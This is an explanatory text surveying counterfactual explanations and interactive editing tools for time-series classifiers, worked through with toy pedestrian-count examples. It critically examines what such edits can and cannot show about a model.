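Clustering software sorts series into groups without any labels, and the user may not know why a series ended up in its group. *GALACTICA* (Fragkathoulas, Psaroudaki and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive system that explains this with counterfactuals, which show what would have to change for the series to move to another cluster.

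Many clustering methods can't assign a new series to a cluster without running again, so there is no classifier to query. *GALACTIC* (Fragkathoulas, Palpanas and Psaroudaki, 2026) therefore trains a stand-in classifier to reproduce the existing assignments. It cuts each series into segments and shuffles the values of one segment at a time among the series in the cluster. If the stand-in's accuracy drops sharply, the segment is important. A gradient search then changes only the important segments until the stand-in assigns the series to another cluster.

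The method also summarises how a whole cluster could move. It treats a change δ as something that the software can add to any series, and looks for a few changes that work for many series at once. In the toy task, δ = (0.41, 0.41, 0.41, 0, 0, 0) turns every weekday whose first three values average more than 0.09 into a weekend. That one line comes close to a global explanation of the classifier. To choose the set, the software minimises a total description length:

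L(D, M) = L(M) + L(D | M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to record the chosen changes and which series each one applies to. L(D | M) is a penalty for every series that none of these changes moves. Adding a change shortens the total description only if it moves enough additional series. Trying every combination is slow, so the software can add changes one at a time, always choosing the one that shortens the description most. Fragkathoulas and colleagues prove that this achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible reduction.

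Galactica has four screens. The first shows the clusters and their subgroups, and the second shows a single series with its counterfactual. The third shows the chosen changes for a whole cluster, and the user can pick one series there to compare the shared change with the change tailored to that series. The fourth overlays counterfactuals from several methods and lists how many time steps and segments each one altered, how large the change was, and how long the computation took.

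A fixed δ works poorly for patterns that can occur anywhere, like the bump in the earlier example. The stand-in classifier is another weakness. Fragkathoulas and colleagues require it to match the clustering on the existing series, but do not claim that it generalises beyond similar data. Every counterfactual is a new series, and many clustering methods provide no direct way to check which cluster a new series would belong to. The published demonstration gives visitors four scenarios to try but does not measure what they learn.

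### What one counterfactual tells the user

A valid counterfactual shows with certainty that making all of its changes together to this series changes the predicted class, so the boundary lies somewhere between the two curves. With the toy weekday and its first guide, the user learns that raising each of the first three values by 0.6 is enough, but the picture doesn't show that raising each by 0.41 would also have been enough.

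Some of the values changed in a counterfactual may have no effect on the class. Suppose an inaccurate attribution had started the window at the fourth value of the toy series and the software had widened it on both sides. The class would have changed only when the window covered all six values. The user would then have seen a slightly different evening as well as a different morning, and might have concluded that the classifier uses both.

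Concluding that an unchanged value doesn't matter is just as risky, and Wachter and colleagues warn against it. They trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race, using data known to produce models biased against Black students. For one Black student with an exam score of 28, the counterfactual with an average predicted grade changed the score to 33.5 and also changed the student's race. For one white student with a score of 39, it changed the score to 34 and left race unchanged. The same network made both predictions, but the white student's counterfactual would not have shown that race affects the network's predictions.

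Two counterfactuals for the same series can differ because the classifier's boundary extends in many directions from T, and each algorithm, distance measure or guide leads to a different point on it. In Schlegel and Seidl's example of an engine recording from FordA, a gradient method might shift the whole curve down slightly, Native Guide might replace one oscillation around time step 100, and an evolutionary method might offer that change and another one in a valley around step 250. All of these could be valid at once. They contradict each other only if the user takes each one as *the* reason for the prediction. Together they show more of the boundary than any one of them does, provided the user can work out what they have in common. In both toy counterfactuals from Native Guide, the early values rise, but a user would still have to guess that their average is what matters.

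People may also read a counterfactual as advice, which it is not designed to give. Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues argue in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent* that the smallest change that flips a prediction is not enough to base clinical recommendations on. Lowering a spike in a recording changes the model's output, but a doctor has to treat the patient, and treatment would alter much of what follows in the series.

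With all these methods, the algorithm decides which change the user sees. A dozen counterfactuals for the toy weekday might all alter the morning, because that is the smallest change that switches the predicted class. A user's suspicion about busy evenings would then remain untested.

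## Editing a series by hand

In an editing tool, the user chooses what to change, rather than an algorithm, and can directly test a suspicion such as the one about busy evenings.

A hand edit is a change that the user makes to a series before the model classifies it again. The user starts with a hypothesis about the classifier, makes a change that should have a particular effect if the hypothesis is right, checks the model's response, revises the hypothesis, and tests it with another edit. *PRAXA* (2025) similarly describes what-if analysis in general as a sequence of user actions and system responses. Some of the tools it covers let the analyst change numbers inside the model, such as the weight of a feature, but the editing tools for time series change only the input.

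### A session with the toy classifier

The toy weekday has a weekend probability of 0.17. Suppose a user who doesn't know the formula wants to find out what change would make the model classify it as a weekend, and first guesses that the day's first value alone determines the classification.

| Edit to the original day | Edited series | Weekend probability | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.2, 0.1, 0.0, 0.6, 0.9, 0.7) | 0.17 | Weekday |
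| Raise the first value by 0.6 | (0.8, 0.1, 0.0, 0.6, 0.9, 0.7) | 0.31 | Weekday |
| Raise each of the first three by 0.5 | (0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 0.7) | 0.60 | Weekend |
| Lower each of the last three by 0.5 | (0.2, 0.1, 0.0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.17 | Weekday |
| Raise the first by 0.8 and the second by 0.7 | (1.0, 0.8, 0.0, 0.6, 0.9, 0.7) | 0.60 | Weekend |

Raising the first value by 0.6 lifts the average of the first three from 0.1 to 0.3 and the score from −1.6 to −0.8. The probability of a weekend nearly doubles, but the class stays the same. The user concludes that the first value matters but isn't enough to change the class, and next raises all three early values by 0.5. This brings their average to 0.6, the score to 0.4 and the probability to 0.60, so the model now classifies the day as a weekend.

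The edit made the start of the day busier but also made the day flatter, so the classifier may be responding to a busy start or to a small difference between the start and the end. Lowering the last three values by 0.5 flattens the day by the same amount but leaves the start quiet. The probability stays at 0.17, so for this day flatness can't be the reason. The last edit in the table adds the same total as the successful one but puts all of it in the first two values. The probability is again 0.60, which suggests that only the total matters.

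With these four edits, the user has come close to the real formula. If the user had stopped after the second edit, which changed the class, they could easily have concluded that the classifier detects flat days. An edit designed to separate the two explanations ruled that out, though it changed nothing on the screen.

However, all four edits start from the same day. The toy classifier applies one formula to every series, so what the user learned carries over to other days. A neural network may respond to the early values on quiet days and to something else on busy ones, and the user would have to repeat the edits on several series to notice.

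### When an edit fails to change the class

The first value counts for a third of the average that determines the prediction, but raising it by 0.6 leaves the label "weekday" unchanged. A user who makes this edit might wrongly conclude that the first value doesn't matter.

No single edit can make the model classify this day as a weekend if the values have to stay between 0 and 1. Raising the first value to 1 gives a weekend probability of 0.37, raising the second gives 0.40, and raising the third gives 0.43. Someone who tried all six values one at a time and watched only the class would never see it change, even though three of the values alone determine the prediction.

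Showing the probability helps because it makes the three early edits look different from the three late ones. But it can also hide the model's response. Suppose a network gives a series a score of −8 and an edit raises it by 0.8, as much as the first edit in the table did. The probability goes from 0.0003 to 0.0007, and most screens would show both as zero. Networks are often this confident, so an edit can move a series a good part of the way to the decision boundary with no visible effect.

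There are also classifiers for which the probability truly doesn't move. Suppose the toy classifier used the largest of the first three values in place of their average:

s = 4 × (largest of the first three values) − 2

A day that starts (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) has a weekend probability of 0.83. Lowering either of the first two values to 0.1 on its own changes nothing, because the other is still 0.9. Lowering both reduces the probability to 0.17. Many neural networks contain steps of this kind, called max pooling, which pass on only the largest of several neighbouring values.

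A failed edit therefore shows only that this particular change was not enough for this particular series. To find values that jointly affect the prediction, a user has to change them together, and there are too many combinations to try without guidance. A FordA recording with 500 time points has 125,250 different continuous stretches, and the user must also choose what to put in them. An attribution or a counterfactual example can suggest where to start.

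### The Bergen tool

In the tool by Håvardstun and colleagues, the user starts with a prototype and a counterfactual example on the same chart. The software finds the prototypes with k-medoids, which sorts series into groups and picks a real series as the centre of each.

The tool colours one class pink and the other blue. It draws a prototype classified as pink as a pink line, and the counterfactual as a dotted blue line only where the two differ. A bar at the top shows how confident the classifier is. The user can change any time point. The tool then immediately reruns the classifier, updates the bar, recolours the line if the class has changed, and computes a new counterfactual.

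Håvardstun and colleagues illustrate this with a session on the Chinatown pedestrian counts. The user starts from a pink prototype and changes some points at the left end of the curve, which is the beginning of the day. Confidence drops, but the line stays pink. After more changes it turns blue, and a last round of changes makes the classifier more confident in the blue class. The falling confidence bar, like the rise from 0.17 to 0.31 in the toy session, lets the user see that an edit is working before the class changes. It also makes sense to continue after the line turns blue, because if the user has the right idea, more of the same change should raise the confidence further.

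The dotted line gives people without a hypothesis a place to start. But they could end up just tracing it point by point, which would teach them little more than looking at the counterfactual. The line can also jump, because the tool recomputes it after every edit and a small edit may make Native Guide pick a different recording as its guide. The user then has to interpret both their own edit and the change in the line. Once the class has flipped, the dotted line shows a way back to the original class.

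The editor would work with any classifier that returns a probability, but the counterfactuals use Class Activation Mapping, an attribution method that works only with certain network designs. Håvardstun and colleagues therefore based their network closely on the one Delaney and colleagues had used for Native Guide.

Some design choices limit what a user can test. The vertical axis in the published screens shows normalised values, so a user who raises the curve at 4 a.m. can't tell how many pedestrians that represents. The tool handles only one variable and two classes. The user also moves points one at a time, which is manageable with 24 hourly values, but changing even a short stretch of a 500-point FordA recording would take dozens of drags.

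Håvardstun and colleagues write that they had not seen such an interactive tool for time series in the research literature, but the Konstanz tool already had draggable points, and a group at MIT had published a heartbeat editor in 2022. Unlike both, the Bergen tool is for a lay audience and came with a controlled experiment.

*An Interactive Tool for Interpretability of Time Series Classification* (Håvardstun, Ferri and Telle, 2024), a five-page paper at the European machine learning conference ECML PKDD, also presents the tool. The University of Bergen has a web demonstration, *Inside the Signal*, which Håvardstun developed to teach people about inspecting time series models. The demonstration is part of a project on machine teaching, the study of how to choose examples that teach a concept efficiently. The project's partners include a research institute in Valencia and the energy companies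 Equinor and Eviny. The university gives no figures on what visitors learn from the demonstration.

### Editing functions in the Konstanz tool

Schlegel and colleagues designed the Konstanz tool for much longer series, so it can change many points at once. When the user drags a point up or down, the software can smooth the surrounding points over a range the user sets, so that the edit doesn't leave an isolated spike.

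Smoothing also changes what the edit tests. Suppose the user drags the second value of the toy weekday up by 0.8, and the software moves each neighbour half as far. The series becomes (0.6, 0.9, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 0.7) and the weekend probability rises to 0.63, because the smoothed edit raises all three values that the classifier uses. Without smoothing, the same drag gives a probability of only 0.37, and the classifier still predicts a weekday. The user learns that raising the second value and its neighbours together is enough to change the prediction, but not which of the three increases were needed.

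For larger changes, the user can brush a stretch, which means selecting it by drawing the mouse across it, and replace its contents in one step. Schlegel and colleagues settled on the options through interviews:

- a global or a local mean
- the inverse of the values
- a moving average or exponential smoothing, both of which flatten out quick fluctuations
- a pattern that strongly activates the network's output for a class of the user's choice.

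As in the perturbation analysis, the result depends on the replacement. If the user replaces each of the first three values of the toy weekday with the mean of those three, 0.1, the probability stays at 0.17, because the classifier uses only that mean. Replacing them with the mean of the whole day, about 0.42, raises the probability to 0.42. Replacing them with their inverse flips the class, as before. Using the mean of the three values removes the shape of the stretch and keeps its level, so it is a good test of whether the shape matters but cannot show whether the stretch does.

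The last option comes from a technique called activation maximisation. An algorithm starts with some series and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the network's output for one class. For the toy classifier's weekend class, with values limited to the range 0 to 1, the first three values would all rise to 1 and the last three would stay where they started. The result needn't look like any weekend in Melbourne, but it gives the user a target to edit towards, and the Konstanz tool can draw it together with the recording.

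After an edit, the tool shows the new prediction with an estimate of its uncertainty, which it obtains from dropout. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units, usually only during training. If the software leaves it on afterwards and classifies the same series many times, the outputs vary, and their spread indicates how far the prediction depends on particular units. For example, outputs of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65 have the same average as outputs of 0.20, 0.65 and 0.95, but a user whose edit has just flipped the prediction should trust the flip more in the first case because the outputs are closer together. The spread describes only the network's output, so a narrow spread is no evidence that the edited series could really occur.

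### Two engineers and a recording of engine noise

While developing the tool, Schlegel and colleagues worked with two signal-processing engineers, first to learn what such users need and later to work on the analysis functions. They used the FordA dataset because it resembles the data the engineers handle in their jobs. Their simple network reached 89.31% accuracy on it, well below the best published result of 96.54%.

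The engineers picked an abnormal series from a critical region of the map and found that the attribution methods disagreed about which of its points mattered. They changed single points that one method had scored as highly relevant, but the prediction hardly moved, so they concluded that even highly relevant points were not enough on their own. They then selected a region around one such point and lowered it with smoothing, which brought it closer to the activation maximisation pattern. The prediction changed to normal, and the engineers suspected that series with lower values are classified as normal.

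The network's three max pooling steps may explain part of this. Each step keeps the largest of five neighbouring values, and together they reduce 500 time points to three or four positions, with nine numbers at each. A change to one point can disappear at any step if a neighbouring value is larger.

The flip does not firmly support the engineers' conclusion about low values, because their edit lowered the region and also changed its shape to resemble a pattern that the software had built to activate the network. Either change could have caused the flip. To separate the two, the engineers could have shifted the region down without altering its shape. They could also have lowered another region of the same length, or raised the same region in a normal recording to see whether it became abnormal. Schlegel and colleagues report none of these tests.

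It is also unclear how typical this series was. Elsewhere in the paper, Schlegel and colleagues write that changing a single point flips this network's prediction in many cases, and suggest that the network has memorised certain patterns. The two observations are compatible, because some series lie much closer to the decision boundary than others, but the paper doesn't report how many series flip this easily. In the session, two experts who had helped to shape the tool used it to move from a poor hypothesis to a better one. Nobody tested whether they would have got there as quickly by looking at a few counterfactuals.

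Schlegel and colleagues then repeated an edit on a more accurate network. They added a fourth convolutional layer and many more filters, which raised the accuracy to 92.11% or 92.82% (they report both figures). For a series that both networks misclassified, a hand edit that corrected the first network's prediction did not change the second's. When they edited other parts of the curve, guided by the second network's activation maximisation pattern, its prediction flipped. Native Guide also found a counterfactual, but it changed more time points than the hand edit.

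They conclude that the better network has learned something different and more robust. The second edit supports "different", at least for this series. The failed first edit alone would not, as a second toy classifier demonstrates. Suppose it uses the same three values but requires a busier start:

s = 4 × (mean of the first three values) − 2.8

This classifier switches to "weekend" at an average of 0.7 instead of 0.5. Raising the first three values of the toy weekday by 0.5 flips the original classifier, but raises the stricter one's output only from 0.08 to 0.40. Both classifiers rely on the same part of the day, but anyone comparing only the two labels would think they rely on different parts. One series that resists one edit is also very weak evidence that the stricter classifier is "more robust". A fair test would apply edits of equal size to many series and count the flips.

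### Edits that match how experts think

The engineers spent some of their session discovering that single points were the wrong unit to edit. In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2022) tried to spare their users that step. They argue that an editor should offer changes that match how its users already think. People don't think about changing a photograph one pixel at a time, so an image editor for this purpose shouldn't work that way, and the researchers apply the same reasoning to heartbeats.

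Their classifier sorts single heartbeats from an electrocardiogram into one normal and three abnormal classes. Together with a cardiologist, they chose four edits: amplify and dampen, which change the height of the curve, and stretch and compress, which change its duration. The user can apply them to the whole beat or to a selected region. Stretching is hard to imitate in the tools from Bergen and Konstanz, where points move up and down, because to broaden a spike, the user would have to set the height of every point on both sides of it.

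After each edit, the tool shows the 50 training beats most similar to the edited beat, coloured by class. It measures similarity using the activations in the network's last hidden layer. If 45 of the 50 are normal, the beat is easy for the network to classify. Each edit adds a new row of 50 beats under the previous one, with lines linking the beats that appear in both. A user can see a partial shift in the classification, as with a confidence bar, and can also look at the recordings behind it.

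Eleven physicians and three medical students tried the editor while thinking aloud. Ten of the 14 used it to test hypotheses about the classifier. One physician examined a beat whose neighbours were mostly ventricular ectopic, meaning extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. The physician guessed that the beat's narrowness was the reason and predicted that stretching it would make it normal. Stretching it did shift the neighbours towards normal, and the physician became more confident that the beat was ventricular ectopic.

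That last step is questionable because another physician in the study named a broad main spike as the sign of a ventricular ectopic beat, which seems to contradict the claim that narrowness marks this class. The edit confirmed a guess about how the classifier responds to width, but it could not confirm that the response was medically correct. The first physician still became more confident in the diagnosis.

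Six participants made several small changes in the editor to see how easily the output shifted. One saw the model's classification of a beat switch quickly from abnormal to normal and began to doubt that the model could tell the two classes apart. Users can do this kind of check without a theory about what the classifier relies on.

Five participants got at least one response they couldn't explain or didn't know how to use. Usually they had expected an edit to move the beat towards an abnormal class, but it moved towards normal. Suresh and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which 89.3% of the beats are normal and only 0.8% belong to the rarest class, so the network learned the rare classes poorly. These participants then relied less on the model, which was reasonable, but they learned nothing about how it worked. Others didn't use the editor on some beats because they had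 no hypothesis to test. This was especially common among the students, who said someone with more experience might know what to try.

### Dragging a point across a map

The Konstanz map tool, described in *Interactive Counterfactual Generation for Univariate Time Series* (Schlegel, Rauscher and Keim, 2024), shows each series as a dot on a map. The user changes a series by dragging its dot to a new place, rather than by editing the curve as in the heartbeat editor. The software then creates a series to match that place and runs the classifier on it.

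The tool uses the projection technique UMAP to make three maps, one each of the recordings, the network's activations and the attributions. Behind the dots is a coloured decision map. To draw it, the software lays a grid over the map, creates a series for each grid position, and colours the position by the classifier's output for that series. If the output for five classes is (0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the colour is a mixture of the five class colours in those proportions. The user can drag a dot from one coloured region towards another. If the class changes, a line with a colour gradient connects the old and new positions. Clicking on an empty spot creates a new series.

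Creating a series from a position, or inverse projection, is harder than projecting a series, because projection reduces 140 measurements to two coordinates. The inverse projection fills in the lost information using the recorded series nearby.

In a simplified version, the software just mixes two series, with the toy weekday at one end of a map and the recorded weekend (0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.9, 0.8) at the other. Halfway between them, the mixture is (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.55, 0.9, 0.75), with a weekend probability of 0.40. The class changes two thirds of the way across, where the first three values average 0.5. The user finds this boundary with one mouse movement, but the movement also changes two of the three evening values, which the classifier doesn't use. A drag on the map can't test whether the evening matters, because the user chooses only a direction and the software changes every value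 that differs in that direction. When editing a curve, the user can choose which time points to change and keep the others fixed.

On the map of activations, an inverse projection returns target activations a* instead of a series, so the software has to build the series from them. It takes a starting series T, runs the network to get its activations a(T), and follows the gradient to change T so that the difference between a(T) and a* shrinks. After a few steps it shows the result. The map of attributions works the same way but takes longer, because the software must recompute the attributions at every step.

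Many series can match the same activations. If the toy classifier's only activation were the mean of the first three values, a target of 0.6 would fit a day that starts (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) as well as one that starts (1.0, 0.8, 0.0), whatever the evening values were. The series the user sees depends on the starting series, so details of the curve may be unrelated to the place the user chose.

The map tool also has a chart that shows a single curve. The user can drag the curve's points up and down while the original stays visible in the background, and the software can project the edited curve back onto all three maps. A user could therefore reach the boundary by dragging a dot, then restore parts of the curve by hand to see which changes the new class depends on.

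### What happened on ECG5000

Schlegel and colleagues demonstrate the map tool on ECG5000, a benchmark of 5,000 electrocardiogram segments with 140 time points each. Its five classes are very uneven. Of the 500 training segments, 292 belong to the first class, 177 to the second, 19 to the third, 10 to the fourth and 2 to the fifth. Their network classifies 90.6% of the training segments and 89.33% of the 4,500 test segments correctly.

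That accuracy is a poor measure of performance on the three rare classes. A classifier that got every segment of the two common classes right and every other segment wrong would score 93.8% on the training data, which is better than this network. Two colours dominate the decision map of attributions, and Schlegel and colleagues infer that the network has mostly failed to learn the rare classes. A table of accuracy by class would have shown this too, with much less effort.

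Dragging worked best on the map of the recordings, where moving a dot towards another cluster produced series that Schlegel and colleagues judged plausible. On the map of activations, it often produced series for the rare classes that the network then classified incorrectly. The researchers sometimes had to drag the dot a step beyond the visible border before the class changed, and they suspect that the gradient search got stuck at a series that only roughly matched the target. On the map of attributions, one of the common classes was hard to hit because its region was so narrow.

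The maps were also inconsistent with one another. As a dot moved steadily across the map of activations, the corresponding dot on the map of attributions jumped around and landed in areas with few recorded series. The network's attributions may change abruptly, or the generated series may have been unlike anything the projection had handled before. Schlegel and colleagues consider the second explanation likely enough to recommend using the maps as a warning. Positions near the edge of a map are the least reliable because there are few nearby recordings from which to build a series.

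UMAP maps vary from run to run, so the same drag can give a different series after the software redraws the map. The classes also share a continuous mixture of colours, so the border the user is supposed to cross is often hard to see. Schlegel and colleagues propose a neural network that learns the inverse projection as a more predictable replacement, and a more varied colour palette.

The tool's developers write in the abstract that it brought "significant improvements in interpretability and user understanding", but the paper contains no user study. Its evidence is the cases above, which they worked through themselves and which document how the software behaves. Dragging a dot may well be easier than reshaping a curve of 140 points, but the user still has to look at the resulting curve and work out what changed.

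### Newer tools, and series with several variables

Tools that let users change parts of a time series and watch the model respond are still rare. In their 2026 survey, Schlegel and Seidl describe such tools as initial work and cite only the two from Konstanz as examples. In some recent systems, an algorithm makes the changes instead of the user. With *CoFE* (2025), for example, a clinician uploads an electrocardiogram, the software generates an altered version that changes the model's output, and the clinician compares the two side by side.

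Schlegel and Seidl suggest a middle way, in which the user marks the stretches that may change and an algorithm searches within them. This would be a good way to test the suspicion about busy evenings. If the user allowed changes only to the last three values of the toy weekday, the algorithm could try thousands of evenings and would never find one that the model classifies as a weekend. That is much stronger evidence than flattening the evening once by hand, and the user would still decide what to test.

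Series with several variables would need such help most. Both Konstanz tools and the Bergen tool display a single curve. *XMTC* (2025) introduces an interactive tool for series with several variables, using recordings of a hand reaching for an object, but it is meant to show how the predicted class changes as more of the movement becomes available. An editor for such data would have to present several curves at once. A patient record with five variables measured hourly for a day already has 120 values to drag.

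As Schlegel and Seidl point out, a change in one variable may also physically require changes in others, and most counterfactual algorithms don't guarantee these either. Suppose a hospital monitor records a patient's pulse from both electrodes on the chest and a sensor on the finger. If a user wants to know how the model responds to a faster heartbeat and raises only the first curve, the two curves will show different heart rates for the same patient.

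## Whether an edited series is a fair test of the model

A user who edits a series and watches the prediction is running a small experiment on the classifier. Learning about a model this way depends on three premises:

1. The model's response to an edit is a fact about the model.
2. That fact bears on how the model treats real series.
3. The user can tell which feature of the edit caused the response.

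The first premise is nearly always true, because a classifier's output for an edited series is as much a part of its behaviour as its output for a recorded one. The premise fails only if the network receives something other than the curve on the screen. For example, if the software rescaled the series to a standard mean and spread after every edit, dragging one point would change every value the network receives. The other two premises are much less certain.

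### Edits that resemble no recording

Training adjusts a network using only the series in the training data, so two networks can agree on all of those series and disagree on others. Suppose no recorded day in the toy pedestrian data has a jump of more than 0.7 between neighbouring values. A second classifier uses the original formula but, when the largest jump in a series exceeds 0.7, adds 5 times the excess to the score. The two classifiers give identical outputs for every recorded day.

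A user now raises the second value of the toy weekday from 0.1 to 1.0, which makes the largest jump 1.0. The original classifier gives a weekend probability of 0.40 and still predicts a weekday, while the second gives 0.75 and predicts a weekend. The user has learned that a sharp jump can make the second classifier predict a weekend. But they would be wrong to think that sharp jumps are why it labels ordinary Saturdays as weekends, because the extra term has never affected its prediction for a recorded day.

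The flip is still a valid finding about robustness. If a faulty counter reports a burst of pedestrians before dawn, the second classifier will misclassify a Tuesday as a weekend, and no test on the recorded days would reveal this. Schlegel and colleagues had such uses in mind for the Konstanz map tool, whose users may want to test a model on data unlike any it has seen.

Kjærnli, Mas-Ribas and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the Robustness of Time-series Forecasting Models with CounterfacTS*, go further and deliberately move series outside the training data. Their tool is for forecasting models, which predict how a series continues. A map shows where the series lies relative to the training data. They argue that conditions change over time, so series that become ordinary in the future may lie where there is little data now.

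A model's response to an edited series is easier to check in forecasting than in classification. The tool can treat the last 24 hours of an altered electricity series as the right answer and measure the forecast's error against them. In a classification task, an edited series has no recorded class. This hardly matters for pedestrian counts, because a faulty counter doesn't change the day of the week. But a spike that a user adds to a heartbeat may be what a cardiologist would call abnormal, in which case the model is right to change its prediction. Someone therefore has to judge which class the edited series belongs to before calling the model fragile.

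### What a single drag changes

Dragging one point can change the level, slope and smoothness of a series together. The table starts from a day with the value 0.4 at all six points and uses the original toy classifier. Slope is measured on the best-fitting straight line, and total movement is the sum of the sizes of the steps between neighbouring values.

| Edit | Mean level | Slope per step | Total movement | Weekend probability |
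|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Raise the second value by 0.4 | 0.47 | −0.034 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| Raise the fifth value by 0.4 | 0.47 | +0.034 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Lower the fifth value by 0.4 | 0.33 | −0.034 | 0.8 | 0.40 |

Raising the second value changes the predicted class to "weekend". The user can't tell from this edit alone whether the classifier responds to the higher level, the falling slope or the rougher curve.

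As a control, raising the fifth value instead produces the same level and roughness but the opposite slope, and the probability stays at 0.40. Level and roughness therefore can't explain the flip, even together. Lowering the fifth value reproduces the slope and roughness, and the prediction again doesn't flip. The only remaining explanations are a higher level combined with a falling slope and the time of day of the change, and the second is correct.

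A classifier that looks for a spike anywhere would also have changed its prediction when the user raised the fifth value. That result would have ruled out the slope as the explanation. The user would then have needed a smooth edit, such as raising all six values by 0.07, to tell whether the classifier was responding to the series' level or its roughness.

Sliders with meaningful names don't solve this problem. Kjærnli and colleagues' tool splits a series into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a remainder, and describes the trend as a straight line plus deviations from it. The slider for the strength of the trend applies a factor f:

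new trend = Θ₁ + f × (Θ₂t + δₜ)

Θ₁ is the starting height of the line, Θ₂ its slope, t the time and δₜ the deviation at that time. Setting f = 2 doubles the slope as well as the deviations. Kjærnli and colleagues' tool therefore recalculates all its descriptive measures after each change, so that the user can at least see the side effects.

### Later values and linked variables

Schlegel and Seidl say an edit has temporal coherence if it preserves the links between earlier and later values. If the original series contains a cause followed by its effect, a coherent edit to the cause also adjusts the effect.

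Chukwu and colleagues' main complaint in a December 2025 position paper is that methods for generating counterfactuals have a "temporal blind spot", because researchers took their definitions and measures from work on tabular data. In their example, an app for people with type 2 diabetes, eating fewer carbohydrates lowers blood glucose at one time and also affects later readings. They propose changing the series at one point, modelling the effect on the rest, and then running the classifier again.

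Changing one reading alone can give a different result from changing it and letting the effect carry over to later readings. Suppose four hourly glucose readings are 8, 12, 11 and 10, and a classifier labels the series "high" if their average exceeds 9.9. The average is 10.25, so the label is "high". Lowering only the second reading by 1 gives an average of 10.0, and the label stays the same. If half of any change carries over to the next hour, the readings become 8, 11, 10.5 and 9.75. Their average is 9.81, so the label changes.

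The isolated edit better tests how much the classifier depends on the second reading, and the coherent edit better indicates what it would output after a smaller lunch, but no single edit is best for both. The second and third premises conflict because an edit that changes only one thing is easy to interpret but often unrealistic, while a realistic edit changes several things at once.

Series with several variables make the conflict worse. In a motor, a rise in current may lead to a rise in temperature, so a user who raises only the temperature changes an effect without its cause. Schlegel and Seidl note that methods that treat each variable separately can show which one the model relies on but may break such links. To preserve the links, the software needs a model of the motor in addition to the classifier.

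Chukwu and colleagues also want counterfactuals to be human-centred, meaning that designers should start from who will use them and what those people can do. A developer looking for a bug can use a change that nobody could carry out, but a patient needs one they can make, such as taking more exercise rather than altering an electrocardiogram. Chukwu and colleagues argue for developing methods with their intended users and evaluating them in the setting where people will use them.

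### How easily noise undoes a flip

The paper's experiment involved no users. It tested whether counterfactuals keep their new class when small random errors creep in. Chukwu and colleagues took four datasets and four methods:

- Native Guide
- AB-CF, which replaces selected segments
- TSEvo, which is evolutionary
- CoMTE, which replaces whole variables with those of a similar series from another class.

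For each combination, they requested one counterfactual for each of 100 randomly chosen test series.

On ECG200, a heartbeat dataset with two classes, between 10 and 40 of the 100 were missing or failed to change the class, depending on the method. Chukwu and colleagues set those aside and added random noise to the remaining counterfactuals and their originals. At a noise level of 0.4 times the series' own standard deviation, fewer than 40% of the counterfactuals from Native Guide and TSEvo kept their new class. More than 65% of the originals kept theirs even with three times as much noise. (One table in the paper shows larger drops in confidence for the originals, which contradicts the text, so two of its columns are probably swapped.)

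Counterfactuals are somewhat fragile by definition, because they are supposed to lie close to the decision boundary. The toy counterfactual (0.61, 0.51, 0.41, 0.6, 0.9, 0.7) is barely across it. At the same noise level, about 39% of its noisy copies would be classified as "weekday" again, while the original weekday would almost never change class.

But that can't be the whole explanation. If noise is equally likely to push a series in either direction, it sends at most half of the copies back across a flat boundary, and on ECG200 more than 60% went back. The counterfactuals may have been in small pockets of the new class, surrounded by the old one, or the noise may have favoured one class. About two thirds of the valid counterfactuals from these two methods moved a series from class 1 to class 0. For those that went the other way, Chukwu and colleagues report that noise raised the confidence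 in class 1. Noise that pushes every series towards class 1 would undo most of the counterfactuals but leave most of the originals in the same class.

CoMTE's counterfactuals performed better. But when a series has only one variable, CoMTE replaces almost the whole curve with a recorded one, so the user learns little about which part matters.

The experiment supports the claim that a flip can be fragile, but it doesn't test whether coherent counterfactuals would be less fragile or more useful to people. For someone editing a series by hand, the result is another reason not to stop at the first flip. They can repeat the edit with slightly different values to see whether the model still predicts the new class.

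### A different prediction and a different outcome

If a festival had filled the street before dawn on the weekday in the toy example, the classifier would have labelled the day a weekend, even though it was still a weekday. An edit can show that the model would have predicted another class, but not whether the outcome itself would have been different.

Changing the prediction is easier to confuse with changing the outcome when people want to change that outcome. *Evaluating the Quality of Counterfactual Explanations in Multivariate Time-Series* (2025) applies counterfactuals to mental health diaries and describes them as a way to find changes that "might prevent" a deterioration. Suppose such a counterfactual adds hours of sleep. If poor sleep is an early symptom of the deterioration and not a cause, the edit will change the prediction, but sleeping longer may not help the patient.

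In principle, a researcher could make the suggested change to the real object and see whether its true class changes. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* points out that this would provide real experimental evidence but that such interventions are severely restricted in practice.

People do confuse what changes a model's prediction with what would change the real outcome. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend who wanted a higher salary. One group saw only questions about nine factors, such as an advanced degree or an office plant. A second group also learned that an AI system predicted a salary below £30,000. A third group saw the prediction and a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted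 a higher salary if the friend had owned an office plant.

The third group was significantly more willing than the other two to recommend that Tom act on the factors. It did not rate them as significantly better predictors of salary than the second group did, so the counterfactuals seem to have changed beliefs about causes in particular. The explanations were single sentences, not curves, and the effect was fairly small, but a second experiment with 271 people found it again.

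### What safeguards keep the user from finding

The smoothing in the Konstanz tool prevents isolated spikes, but it also hides how the model responds to them. In the earlier smoothed edit, the toy weekday became (0.6, 0.9, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 0.7). Its largest jump is 0.5, so the classifier that reacts to sharp jumps gives the same probability as the original classifier, 0.63. A user who only makes smoothed edits like this one will never discover the fault. Smoothing also doesn't guarantee a realistic series, since a crowd that gathers gradually at four in the morning may be just as unlikely as one that appears suddenly.

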